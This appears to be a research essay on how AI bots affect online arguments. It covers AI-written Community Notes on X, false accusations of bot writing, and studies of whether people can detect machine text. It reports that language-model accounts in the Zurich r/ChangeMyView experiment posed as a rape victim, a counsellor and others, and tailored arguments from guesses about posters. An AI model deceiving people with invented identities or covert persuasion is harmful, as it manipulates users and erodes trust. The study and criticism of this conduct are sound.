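Finally, he expects most chatbots to promote cryptocurrency scams. People rarely change their minds about communism or vaccines, so a bot's owner would do better to sell something. People also have room for only so many online friends, and commercial bots would take most of those places. The spam that aphyr deals with fits this prediction. So does the fact that a scam-detection service is among the main sources cited by volunteers who write corrections on X (formerly Twitter), which R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* attributes to the number of crypto posts they flag. But communism and vaccines are still good subjects for wearing people down, because people never stop arguing about them.

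### Alexander's predictions for 2030

Alexander attached probabilities to several predictions so that people could check them later.

| Prediction for 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of his readers will report having had a good friend for over a month who was secretly a chatbot, or whom they strongly suspect of it | 95% |
| His readers' median estimate of the secret chatbots among the accounts they follow on Twitter will be 5% or less | 85% |
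| The same estimate will be 1% or less | 60% |
| AI will be unable to write a post as good as one at the 75th percentile of his own | 45% |
| Humans will write most of the top ten politics blogs on Substack | 90% |

None of these predictions can be scored as of December 2026, because none comes due before 2030. Alexander put the one about his own blog at 45%, which means he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would match his better posts. There is evidence that people already prefer short factual corrections written by a language model to those written by humans, but Alexander's test is much harder, because the AI fails if there is any kind of post he writes that it can't imitate.

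The predictions about friends and followed accounts count only the bots that readers discover or suspect. If half of the accounts someone followed were perfect fakes, the survey would still support Alexander. The predictions also concern deception and influence, so all of them could come true even if many people had stopped arguing online.

### Answering with the same software

In a post of 31 March 2026, the blogger Konstantin Schubert argued that AI has begun to narrow the gap described by Brandolini's law, between the effort of producing nonsense and the greater effort of refuting it. AI Productivity's *AI Is Narrowing the Gap That Brandolini's Law Created* summarises his argument, which is mostly about paperwork. A vendor sends a 40-page contract for an ordinary software subscription, or a large company files 500 pages of objections to a proposed regulation. The length wears people down,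 and most sign, give up or hire a lawyer at $400 an hour. A language model can read the contract in seconds, point out the unusual clauses and draft a response.

The same article warns that a confident answer with a subtle mistake can be worse than no answer, so someone still has to know the subject. It also says that a vendor that once needed ten lawyers to write intimidating contracts may now need three. *Adversarial Communication* (2026), a programmer's essay, goes further and says that language models turn Brandolini's law "from a linear advantage into an exponential one". "Exponential" is probably just emphasis, and the essay's example is a political debate, not a contract.

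These two arguments are about different situations, and Schubert's is strong for the customer but doesn't carry over easily to a public dispute. The vendor sends one contract, however long, and the customer only needs to understand it well enough to decide whether to sign. In a public dispute, the sender can follow one message with a thousand more, and opponents will seize on any mistake in the reply.

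The best evidence that a language model can patiently answer people's arguments is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in *Science* in 2024. About 2,200 Americans described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

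Few people would take each of a stranger's claims seriously and look up the facts behind it. A model can do this for many people at once. But the participants had agreed to take part and stayed for the whole conversation. Someone trying to exhaust an opponent doesn't intend to listen, and can answer a good rebuttal by raising a new point.

### Machine-written corrections on X

The largest trial of automated defence is Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers on X add short, sourced corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In September 2025, X began to accept notes written by AI, which need the same ratings from human volunteers to appear.

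Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer for three months. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among centrists and shrank towards the extremes, faster on the right. Raters praised the AI notes more often for their sources and called them argumentative less often. They also complained more often that an AI note wasn't needed, typically because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

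Even so, X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of the gap. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 against 0.18.

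Across the whole programme, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones from September 2025 to March 2026, according to R Street, a Washington think tank. These raw rates aren't directly comparable because the notes were on different posts. AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have already flagged, whereas volunteers can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone will see. The safest reading is that a well-built AI writer is at least as good as the average volunteer. Columbia Journalism Review likewise found AI notes neither obviously better nor obviously worse than human ones, with large differences between developers.

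However, rating the notes took longer than writing them. R Street counted 304 ratings for each AI note shown to readers and 908 for each human one. At an assumed minute and a half per rating, each note shown took about 7.6 hours of volunteers' time if a machine wrote it and nearly 23 hours if a person did. In seven months, volunteers spent an estimated 43,100 hours rating AI notes, including about 6,900 hours marking them as unnecessary.

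X's staff treat raters' time as the limit on the system. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an AI writer that discards most of its work before anyone sees it. In four weeks of June 2026, it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted roughly 40,000, of which some 3,600 reached readers. It also monitors the first few ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail. It supplied 52% of the notes on display and used 22% of the ratings. It passes Herbert Simon's test of taking in more information than it puts out. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day has grown by 86% since AI writers were introduced.

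That still leaves most posts uncorrected. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed any, and notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement was over. A note spares people from arguing in the thread, because one correction serves everybody who sees the post, but much of the arguing has already happened if the note arrives that late.

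The trial also bears on Alexander's guess about who would gain most. In May, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* attributed the bots' rise to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. By October it was clear that X ran most of the successful bots. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that six accounts using X's software wrote 55% of all notes on display in September. The programme now depends on X for most of its text, although X founded it to take decisions about truth away from the company. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and Miller and colleagues say that X's AI writer gets no inputs that other AI writers can't get. But outsiders have to pay to search posts on X, while DiResta says X's engineers can do so for free. X also trained a version of its chatbot Grok on Community Notes data, though its terms bar outsiders from training a frontier model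 on X content.

An independent defender has a harder time. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI writer for the 2026 American midterms. The first obstacle is access to facts, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors (DiResta 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). The bot often has to wait for a journalist to report what an election official has already said. It could read posts on X for a fee, which DiResta describes as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

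Getting raters to agree was even harder. When influencers claimed that someone had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, the governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed the claim. People and machines proposed notes, but none passed the raters' vote. Requiring raters to agree makes notes trustworthy, but it also blocks them on the most partisan subjects, where people are most likely to be exhausting each other.

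### Whether attack or defence gains more

As both sides get cheaper tools, the balance between them depends on which costs fall. Suppose that a message costs *a* to send. Answering it costs *m* + *h*, where *m* is work that software can do, such as searching and drafting, and *h* is work that takes a person, such as checking the draft and deciding to post it. Each dollar that the attacker spends then creates this many dollars of work for the defender:

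(*m* + *h*) / *a*

If all three costs fell at the same rate, this ratio would stay the same. But cheaper models reduce *a* and *m* and have little effect on *h*, so the ratio rises.

The earlier figures allow a rough comparison if a defender's time is worth $15 an hour, the value R Street uses for volunteers. A troll-farm post cost 44 cents, and 12 minutes spent answering it unaided costs $3, about seven times as much. When both sides use language models, the attacker's reply costs $0.00035, and one minute spent checking a drafted answer costs 25 cents, about 700 times as much. The defender's cost fell by a factor of 12 and the attacker's by more than 1,200. The 12 minutes and one minute are invented, but no reasonable change to them would close the gap between those two factors.

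This counts only messages that someone answers one at a time, which a defender can avoid doing. A note on X answers a claim once for all readers. A filter can remove messages before anyone sees them, if it can identify the right ones. Raising *a* also helps, and the cost of fake accounts already puts it well above the price of the text. So Alexander's view could hold for platforms that make accounts expensive but not for a comment section that anyone can join for free.

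Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, see no simple way to tell whether AI's benefits will outweigh its harms. They mention the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which eventually reopened to submissions and says it can separate human stories from machine-written ones well enough, though no one knows how long that will last.

### When machines answer machines

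A defender could also remove *h* by letting the software post its answers unchecked. Both sides would then spend about the same effort, and their models could exchange replies without taking up either owner's time. For a pointless quarrel, that might be an improvement. But in a dispute that people care about, they would no longer be taking part, and an onlooker who wanted to know what others thought would find only an exchange between programs.

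Even a helpful bot may leave people feeling that a discussion was less fair. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) put people in groups of four or five to discuss AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot three times suggested an argument that nobody had made. In the second of two experiments, groups with a bot openly labelled as an AI moderator raised 16.6 different arguments on average, against 15.4 in groups without a bot. People in the groups with the bot were also less likely to feel that everyone had a fair chance to contribute, although the bot had no measurable effect on how evenly they took part. This drop did not appear in the first experiment, so it may not be reliable.

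On X, many users now ask Grok whether a post is true instead of requesting a Community Note. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes research in which requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. A second team also saw fewer notes but had no evidence that Grok was the cause. Later figures from R Street are more reassuring, with human notes holding fairly steady at between 54,000 and 70,000 a month while monthly AI notes rose from 93 to more than 8,000.

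X's staff note that 42% of the posts with a visible note have only AI notes, and they infer that people saw no need to add their own. Those people may equally have given up writing notes, or might never have written about those posts. Volunteers were already leaving before the AI writers arrived. According to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, 63% of people who joined in the first half of 2023 were still writing notes six months after their first one, compared with only 44% of those who joined in the second half of 2024.

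## The view that suspicion does more harm than volume

The two views so far concern how much machine text people will have to deal with. Supporters of a third view think the amount matters less than the doubt it creates. Once people know that any stranger online could be a program, they may reply less, dismiss real opponents as bots and stop talking to people they don't already know, even in a forum with hardly any bots.

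The philosopher Aaron Schultz relates this to the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, but this rarely matters face to face, because nobody stops to ask whether the person across the table is a person. In *No Ghosts in the Machine*, Schultz (2025) writes that the question now comes up online with every comment and email. In one of his examples, someone argues about a war for days and lies awake at night, furious that anyone could hold the opposing view. If the opponent was a program built to contradict everyone, the anger was like "getting mad at a toaster for toasting bread". The person would also come away with a false idea of what the other side believes.

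Someone who has learned this lesson may then hold back from real people. *RealityTest* (2026) lists Reddit posts, many from dating forums, by people who were unsure what they were talking to. One is titled "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me". Another describes a match that looked and talked like a bot "but was not a bot". The list comes from a search for phrases such as "am I talking to a bot", so it shows that such things happen but not how often.

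### How unsure people are

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. According to MarketingProfs' *More Concerned Than Excited*, 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made something, but 53% were not confident that they could. Search Engine Journal reports that 12% were confident. The question covered pictures and videos as well as text, so the results are only a rough guide to how people feel about comments.

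Newer figures are scarce. The published results of Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, a survey about AI from February 2026, do not include the question. Tatar-inform's *Почти половина россиян не может отличить контент ИИ от реальности* reported in July 2026 that 46% of people polled in Russia said they could not tell real images and recordings from AI ones, but the poll did not cover text.

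People are probably right to doubt their ability to spot machine-written text, since they do badly at it in experiments. Those results don't show whether the doubt makes them treat others worse. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Participants trusted hosts less when their profiles were labeled as written with an AI writing assistant.

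Later experiments with labels found weaker effects. Li and Yang reported in 2024 that labeling a text as AI-generated had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought it was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) did find a drop, but called the effects "limited in scope". Labeling an article is also a poor way to simulate the suspicion that the person one is arguing with doesn't exist.

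### Who gets called a bot

People were calling each other bots long before ChatGPT. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, searched English replies on Twitter from 2007 to 2022 and found about 9 million accusations. Up to 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" in these replies included "software" and "script", and many of the targets had posted repetitive spam. From 2017, the closest words were "troll" and "idiot". By 2021, thirteen of the twenty largest groups of tweets that drew accusations were about politics.

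The three researchers also checked whether the accusations were accurate. They took accounts that at least two people had accused and looked up their scores on Botometer, a tool that estimates how automated a Twitter account is. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have slightly higher scores (a correlation of 0.23). Afterwards there was almost no correlation (0.08). Botometer is sometimes wrong, but the change suggests that people had come to use "bot" as an insult.

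Accusations of AI writing seem to have gone the same way. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, analysed 25 million comments posted between 2023 and 2026 on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They used a language model to judge a sample of 7,500 accusations, and classified 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was trying to do. The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and 94% of the insults involved the word "slop". As a control, Miklian and Katsos tracked older words for fakery, such as "shill" and "astroturf". These showed no such rise, so people had not just become ruder about fakes in general. The dominant tone also shifted from mockery towards policing who belongs and protesting against the wider system.

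They then tested whether accusers were responding to machine style. They matched comments that had drawn an accusation with similar comments that had not, and compared the two groups on features that statistically distinguish AI prose from human prose. Those features did not predict which human comments people accused. Miklian and Katsos conclude that the accusations work as social gatekeeping, and that better detection software would not stop them.

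This is good evidence that accusers are poor judges of style, but it doesn't give their error rate. The test concerned human writing, so it doesn't show how many machine comments the accusers caught. They may also have used clues outside the prose, such as an account posting thirty long comments in an hour. The tenfold rise is in the share of accusations with an insulting label, which could grow even if the number of accusations stayed the same.

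Book reviews show a similar mixture of insult and evidence. Some reviewers in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) applied the term "AI-generated" to books that cannot contain text from a language model, apparently to mean that the writing was dull or repetitive. Of the 36 accusations that the researchers could classify, seven came from reviewers who gave no evidence. Four came from reviewers who pointed to AI output still visible in the book, which is about the strongest evidence a reviewer could give.

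Private suspicion looks more accurate than public accusation. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied nearly 1.2 million checks that ordinary users ran on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. They mostly checked established accounts, with a median age of almost four years, twice that of Twitter accounts in general. They checked accounts with the automatic names that people associate with bots hardly more often than chance would predict. Most accounts were checked only once, but 801 were each checked by at least five different people on a single day. These had higher bot scores, and by August 2026 the platform had suspended 22% of them, compared with an estimated 13% of checked accounts overall. Suspicious users may have reported the accounts, which would raise that figure, but when several people separately suspect the same account, they have probably noticed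 something real.

Accounts that mostly reply to others, the kind that matters most in a dispute, are the exception in Elmas's data. Those checked by a crowd had a median bot score of 0.48, the lowest of any group and well below the 0.67 for accounts that mostly reposted. Elmas suggests that when people check a combative opponent, the opponent is usually human.

### False accusations on AskHistorians

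Gilbert cites an estimate that only about 5% of the content on Reddit is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn. Yet on Reddit's AskHistorians forum, members increasingly accuse each other of being AI or using it. The forum does get AI-powered bots, but members rarely accuse those. They often accuse real experts, including a famous historian who had taken part for years. The forum's rules may contribute, because they require long, comprehensive answers like those chatbots tend to write.

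Gilbert says the accusations fall more often on people who are still learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and on people with disabilities. Some of the accused withdraw from the community. The moderators delete all public accusations, but they have also banned real people they mistook for bots. Although the forum allows some use of AI and lets people appeal, Gilbert has seen members leave after a false flag. This is a moderator's account without counts, but if it is typical, suspicion drives out some of the people whose answers take longest to write and are hardest to replace.

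Autistic people report similar experiences. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) mention a professor who was falsely accused of writing emails with AI and said such allegations are common for autistic people. They tested only software and found only a small difference, so the evidence that human readers are biased in this way remains anecdotal.

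An accusation can also wear someone down directly. Typing "this is AI" takes seconds, and no reply can disprove it, because a language model could also claim to be human. The accuser has the advantage that Brandolini described, without using a machine. In the Twitter data that Assenmacher and colleagues collected, 983 people called the same account a bot, 1,321 times in total, and one user accused 747 different accounts. Accusations also affect bystanders. Users of Hacker News started a thread called *How do we handle the rise of low quality "This is LLM" comments?*, and one of them suggested flagging both machine-written comments and complaints about them.

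### The liar's dividend

Suspicion can also be useful to people with something to hide. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. When everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught doing wrong can call the real evidence fake, and more people will find that plausible. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, tried something like it by saying that images of police violence in Catalonia included "fake photos".

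Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can evade accountability by dismissing true stories as fake. They ran five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

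Both versions worked against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a claim of misinformation, the share was 32% to 34%. The claims mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video, although blaming opponents helped in one later experiment. The claims were also more effective than an apology. According to a short summary of the research, Schiff and colleagues could eliminate the gains with a fact-check.

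Other results fit the suspicion view less well. The false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media, and they had mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal. Some participants may have rallied to a politician they liked without really doubting the facts. In some comparisons, an ordinary denial that didn't mention misinformation also worked about as well, so part of the dividend may be the benefit liars have always gotten from denying things. The last experiment took place in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and none of the experiments included a claim that a crowd of critics were bots.

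In an online dispute, the worrying claim is that one's opponents are bots. Elmas recounts that in October 2022 Elon Musk polled his Twitter followers on a peace plan for Ukraine and, when the vote turned against it, blamed a "bot attack". Later that month, many Botometer users checked political accounts that posted in Ukrainian and Russian, including one belonging to the presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak, who had publicly opposed the plan. Bots may well have voted, but blaming them also made it easier to ignore the people who disagreed. A council that receives a thousand angry comments about a planning decision could do the same, and the residents would have no easy way to prove that they are real people.

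### Whether suspicion saves attention

Suspicion can be useful. In *A Silver Lining of Slop*, the programmer Stephen Brennan (2026) says he usually takes an obvious AI comment as a reminder to stop reading comments. If more people did this, large amounts of machine text would use up less of their time. The user in Iowa who told Humphrys's program that he might as well be talking to a robot would have saved most of his afternoon if he had stopped there.

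He stayed, however, and suspicion often doesn't make people leave. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), an experiment on how people use language models around disinformation, participants suspected that one member's posts came from AI but put up with them for several rounds. Suspicion also takes time. In the earlier example, someone who answers half of all replies gets through about 10 in an hour. If they also spend a minute on each reply wondering who wrote it, they get through about 8. They get through more than before only if the doubt makes them answer far fewer replies. If they answer one in ten, they get through about 24 in an hour, even with the extra minute.

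How much people lose by answering less depends on how many of the replies they get come from humans. Suppose a reader dismisses 60% of machine replies and 20% of human ones. These rates are invented, and they are generous about the reader's ability to tell the two apart.

| Share of replies that come from machines | Machine replies dismissed, per 100 received | Human replies dismissed, per 100 received | Humans among all those dismissed |
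|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 19 | 86% |
| 50% | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 80% | 48 | 4 | 8% |

This reader's suspicion works well in a thread badly flooded with machine-written replies. But where machines write only 5% of replies, roughly the estimate for Reddit, six out of seven replies the reader dismisses come from people. The view is therefore most convincing for places with few bots, as its supporters say, and it is bad advice for someone reading a badly flooded thread.

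### Attrition by another route

Suspicion mainly makes people less willing to continue. If doubt makes one side of a dispute give up while the other carries on, the result is the same as if bots had exhausted the side that quit. The effect of a flood of machine-written text may then last after the flood ends, because people who have wasted an evening on a program will be slower to answer the next stranger. But suspicion also does harm where nobody is trying to win a dispute, as with the dating match who vanished or a historian who leaves AskHistorians after an accusation. In such cases it is a separate harm, because it hurts people without giving any side an advantage.

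The effects of suspicion and volume can look alike from outside because both make people go quiet, but when people leave and who leaves would help tell them apart. People worn down by volume should leave after long exchanges or many replies in a row, whereas suspicious people may leave after one message or never join in. Volume should be hardest on those who answer most, especially on the outnumbered side, while suspicion should fall on newcomers and people whose writing seems odd to others, whichever side they take.

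An experiment could better separate the effects of suspicion and volume. Researchers could set up discussion groups without any bots and tell half of them that some members might be machines. If the groups that were told this replied less, suspicion alone would be responsible. In other groups, where everyone had already met on a video call, the researchers could raise the number of messages and see how many people gave up from volume alone. The Airbnb experiment resembled the first half of this design, but its participants judged profiles and did not debate anyone.

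Platforms could learn something similar from their own changes. Suppose a site confirmed that a real person ran each account, and people started talking to strangers again while the number of posts stayed the same. That would mean suspicion had been keeping them away. If they came back only after the site limited how much anyone could post, volume was the likelier cause. News about bots offers another test. Elmas found that cases of several people checking the same account at once peaked around the 2022 dispute over how many bots Twitter had. If people also replied to strangers less in those weeks, without any rise in automated posts, that would support the suspicion view.

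## Can people tell that they are arguing with a machine?

Suspicion would do less harm if it were accurate, because people could ignore the machines and keep answering each other. Accurate suspicion would also make it harder to wear people down, since a covert bot can usually keep someone busy only while they believe it is a person.

How often people recognize that they are arguing with a machine depends on whether they see a single comment, read a whole thread, or can ask questions and get replies. The best-documented case from a real forum mostly involved single comments.

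### The Zurich experiment

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue them out of it, and a poster whose view shifts awards the responsible commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich joined these arguments with some 34 accounts whose comments came from language models. They told nobody on Reddit until they had finished.

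The researchers described their method in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments, and the models used those guesses to tailor the reply. In the third, a model with extra training on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply. Each time, the software produced 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted.

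| Source of the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with guesses about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Models that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised comments, at 18%, did better than about 98% of the forum's experts, whom the researchers defined as regulars with at least 30 deltas. But comments written without guesses about the poster did nearly as well.

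The gap between models and humans is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. Each model comment was the best of 16 attempts, while the human figure includes hastily written comments. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, then dropped more than half because someone had since deleted them. If posters who read nothing convincing are more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make every commenter look more persuasive. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the study did not control for trolls or other people's bots, so some of the posters it counted as persuaded may not have been people.

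### Objections and defence

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told users in late April. The CMV Mod Team's announcement, *META* (2025), said that the forum bans undisclosed AI and that the moderators would have refused permission. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators also objected that the researchers had an ethics commission's approval for arguments based on values, but switched to personalised ones without going back to it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the model that profiled users, which falsely stated that these users "have provided informed consent".

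The researchers replied that telling users would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics commission at first also defended the study, telling the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

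That is a good answer on persuasion, but a downloaded archive can't show whether people in a live thread would notice a machine. The case for secrecy was therefore stronger for detection, which the draft covers in only a few lines. Even then, it supported withholding the information from individual users, not bypassing their moderators. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator said the moderation team was happy to help researchers who asked first.

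Outside opinion was mostly hostile. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch reported. Gilbert, the AskHistorians moderator, who also directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought it had damaged the forum and asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal commission on research ethics, said the issue went beyond deception and accused the team of deliberately breaking the rules on which a community had built its trust.

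Reddit banned all the accounts. Ben Lee, the company's top lawyer, condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, promised not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

It is less clear who was responsible. The university's ethics committee had warned in advance that the study was "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The committee later gave the principal investigator a formal warning. But the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran.

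### What the case shows about detection

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. Taken at face value, that means nobody detected the AI in four months and more than a thousand posts.

But users had a reason to keep quiet, because the forum evidently discouraged them from calling each other bots. The moderators' announcement begins with a note for readers who wonder how to discuss fake AI accounts without violating the forum's Rule 3, and it relaxes the rules for that thread. A user who had doubts could also have scrolled on without commenting, and the researchers could not have known.

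Reddit seems to have been better than its users at spotting the accounts. Only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list, because the company had already removed the others for breaking its terms of service. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Lee says the company didn't know about the experiment, so it presumably caught them as ordinary fakes, perhaps from how they behaved rather than what they wrote.

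The bots hardly argued, which matters more for attrition. The archive that Reddit later let the moderators release contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so at most 17 can be a second comment in the same thread. The archive may be missing some replies, because The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. Still, the typical user saw one polished comment from a stranger and never had to deal with the same account again.

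The experiment is fairly good evidence that a single comment can pass as human in a forum where people read carefully, but it is no evidence that a machine could still pass as human after twenty exchanges with someone who is losing patience. The researchers counted deltas and did not measure exhaustion. They did not report how long people spent answering the bots or whether anyone gave up on a discussion because of them.

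### What the comments were like

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used the archive to classify all 1,532 of the models' comments. The median length was 226 words, and half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words. At 250 words a minute, the median comment takes almost a minute to read, about four times as long as the quick skim in the earlier time calculation. The lengths are also oddly regular, which a reader couldn't notice from one comment but might notice after comparing thirty from the same account.

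About 67% of the comments involved social identity. In 43%, the account claimed an identity or experience, such as a profession or a past trauma. All of these claims were false, since a language model has no job and no past. In 46%, the comment referred to other people's identities, which Jaidka and Ahmed call targeting. They apply that label to a lot of harmless material, including a comment about mental health that mentions teenagers, so the 46% doesn't mean that nearly half of the comments played on the poster's own background.

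Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the comments with earlier studies' findings on human counter-arguments from the same forum. Most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, and those that do tend to rely on personal experience. In contrast, 75% of the models' comments cited outside sources, such as laws or research, and 65% cited personal experience. Humans agree and disagree with the poster about equally often, whereas 93% of the models' comments contained some disagreement, though most of them also conceded a point.

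These contrasts are suggestive at best, because the human figures come from other threads and the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge it, which raises disagreement whether a person or a machine is writing. A language model also assigned the labels, though Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

If the contrasts hold up, they could help software detect bots more than they help people. A reader would need to know how often humans cite research in such arguments before a citation could seem suspicious. The invented experiences probably made the bots harder to spot, because people tend to take a personal story as a sign that a person is writing.

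### Judging one comment

Controlled tests avoid some of the guesswork about the Reddit users, because participants know that machines are present and have to identify them. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, gave 1,095 people two short threads each, with an opening post and five replies per thread. Participants clicked on every reply they thought came from a bot. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

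Participants classified 42% of the replies correctly. A coin toss would have scored 50%, but people were not really worse than chance at telling the two kinds of text apart. The replies came from an earlier experiment in which bots had written about 85% of the content. If the short threads had a similar mix, marking every reply as bot-written would have scored about 85%. Participants instead assumed that most replies were human. They mistook bots for people in about 49% of all judgements, and people for bots in only about 9%.

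The test may also have been harder for them than judging posts on a real forum. The humans in the earlier experiment were playing characters from written descriptions, much like those given to the bots, so their replies may have sounded less natural than usual.

People's habit of assuming that they are arguing with a human works well only where bots are rare, and they have no obvious way to notice when bots have become common.

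### Judging a thread

Machine writing should be easier to recognize in a whole conversation, since the participants can contradict each other or all sound alike. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real Reddit discussions from December 2023 and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite every comment, keeping the same usernames, structure and approximate word counts. They showed 203 people the real and artificial versions side by side. People picked the real one 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were right more often when the artificial version came from GPT-4o (66%) than when it came from Llama 3 (56%).

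Longer threads did not make the task reliably easier. Accuracy seemed to rise as threads grew to eight comments, but it was back near chance at 16. Only accuracy at eight comments differed significantly from accuracy at one, so the rise and fall may be partly noise. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that people lost focus in the longest threads. If so, a flood of comments makes machine-written text harder to detect.

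The test was easier than spotting machine-written text on Reddit in two ways. Participants saw the human version of a thread beside the fake one, which nobody on Reddit can do, and the models that wrote the fakes had only brief instructions to behave like Reddit users, with no individual characters. The participants who scored best mostly said they had recognised the machine text by its style, which was too formal or polished. Some also noticed the lack of personal opinions and anecdotes found in a real thread, but the Zurich accounts supplied these in large numbers.

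### Questioning a live partner

Someone in a dispute can question their opponent as well as read what they write. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested with 284 students and online workers whether people can identify a machine this way. In each of the 1,023 games analysed, an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and then had to say which was the human. Random guessing would pick the machine as the human half of the time.

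| Machine | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| Eliza, the 1960s chatbot | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% |

When a prompt told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Without that persona, they usually identified the same model as the machine. How well people detect a machine therefore depends a good deal on how much effort its operator puts into disguising it. Some operators make no effort, such as those who let ChatGPT's refusal messages appear on Twitter in 2023.

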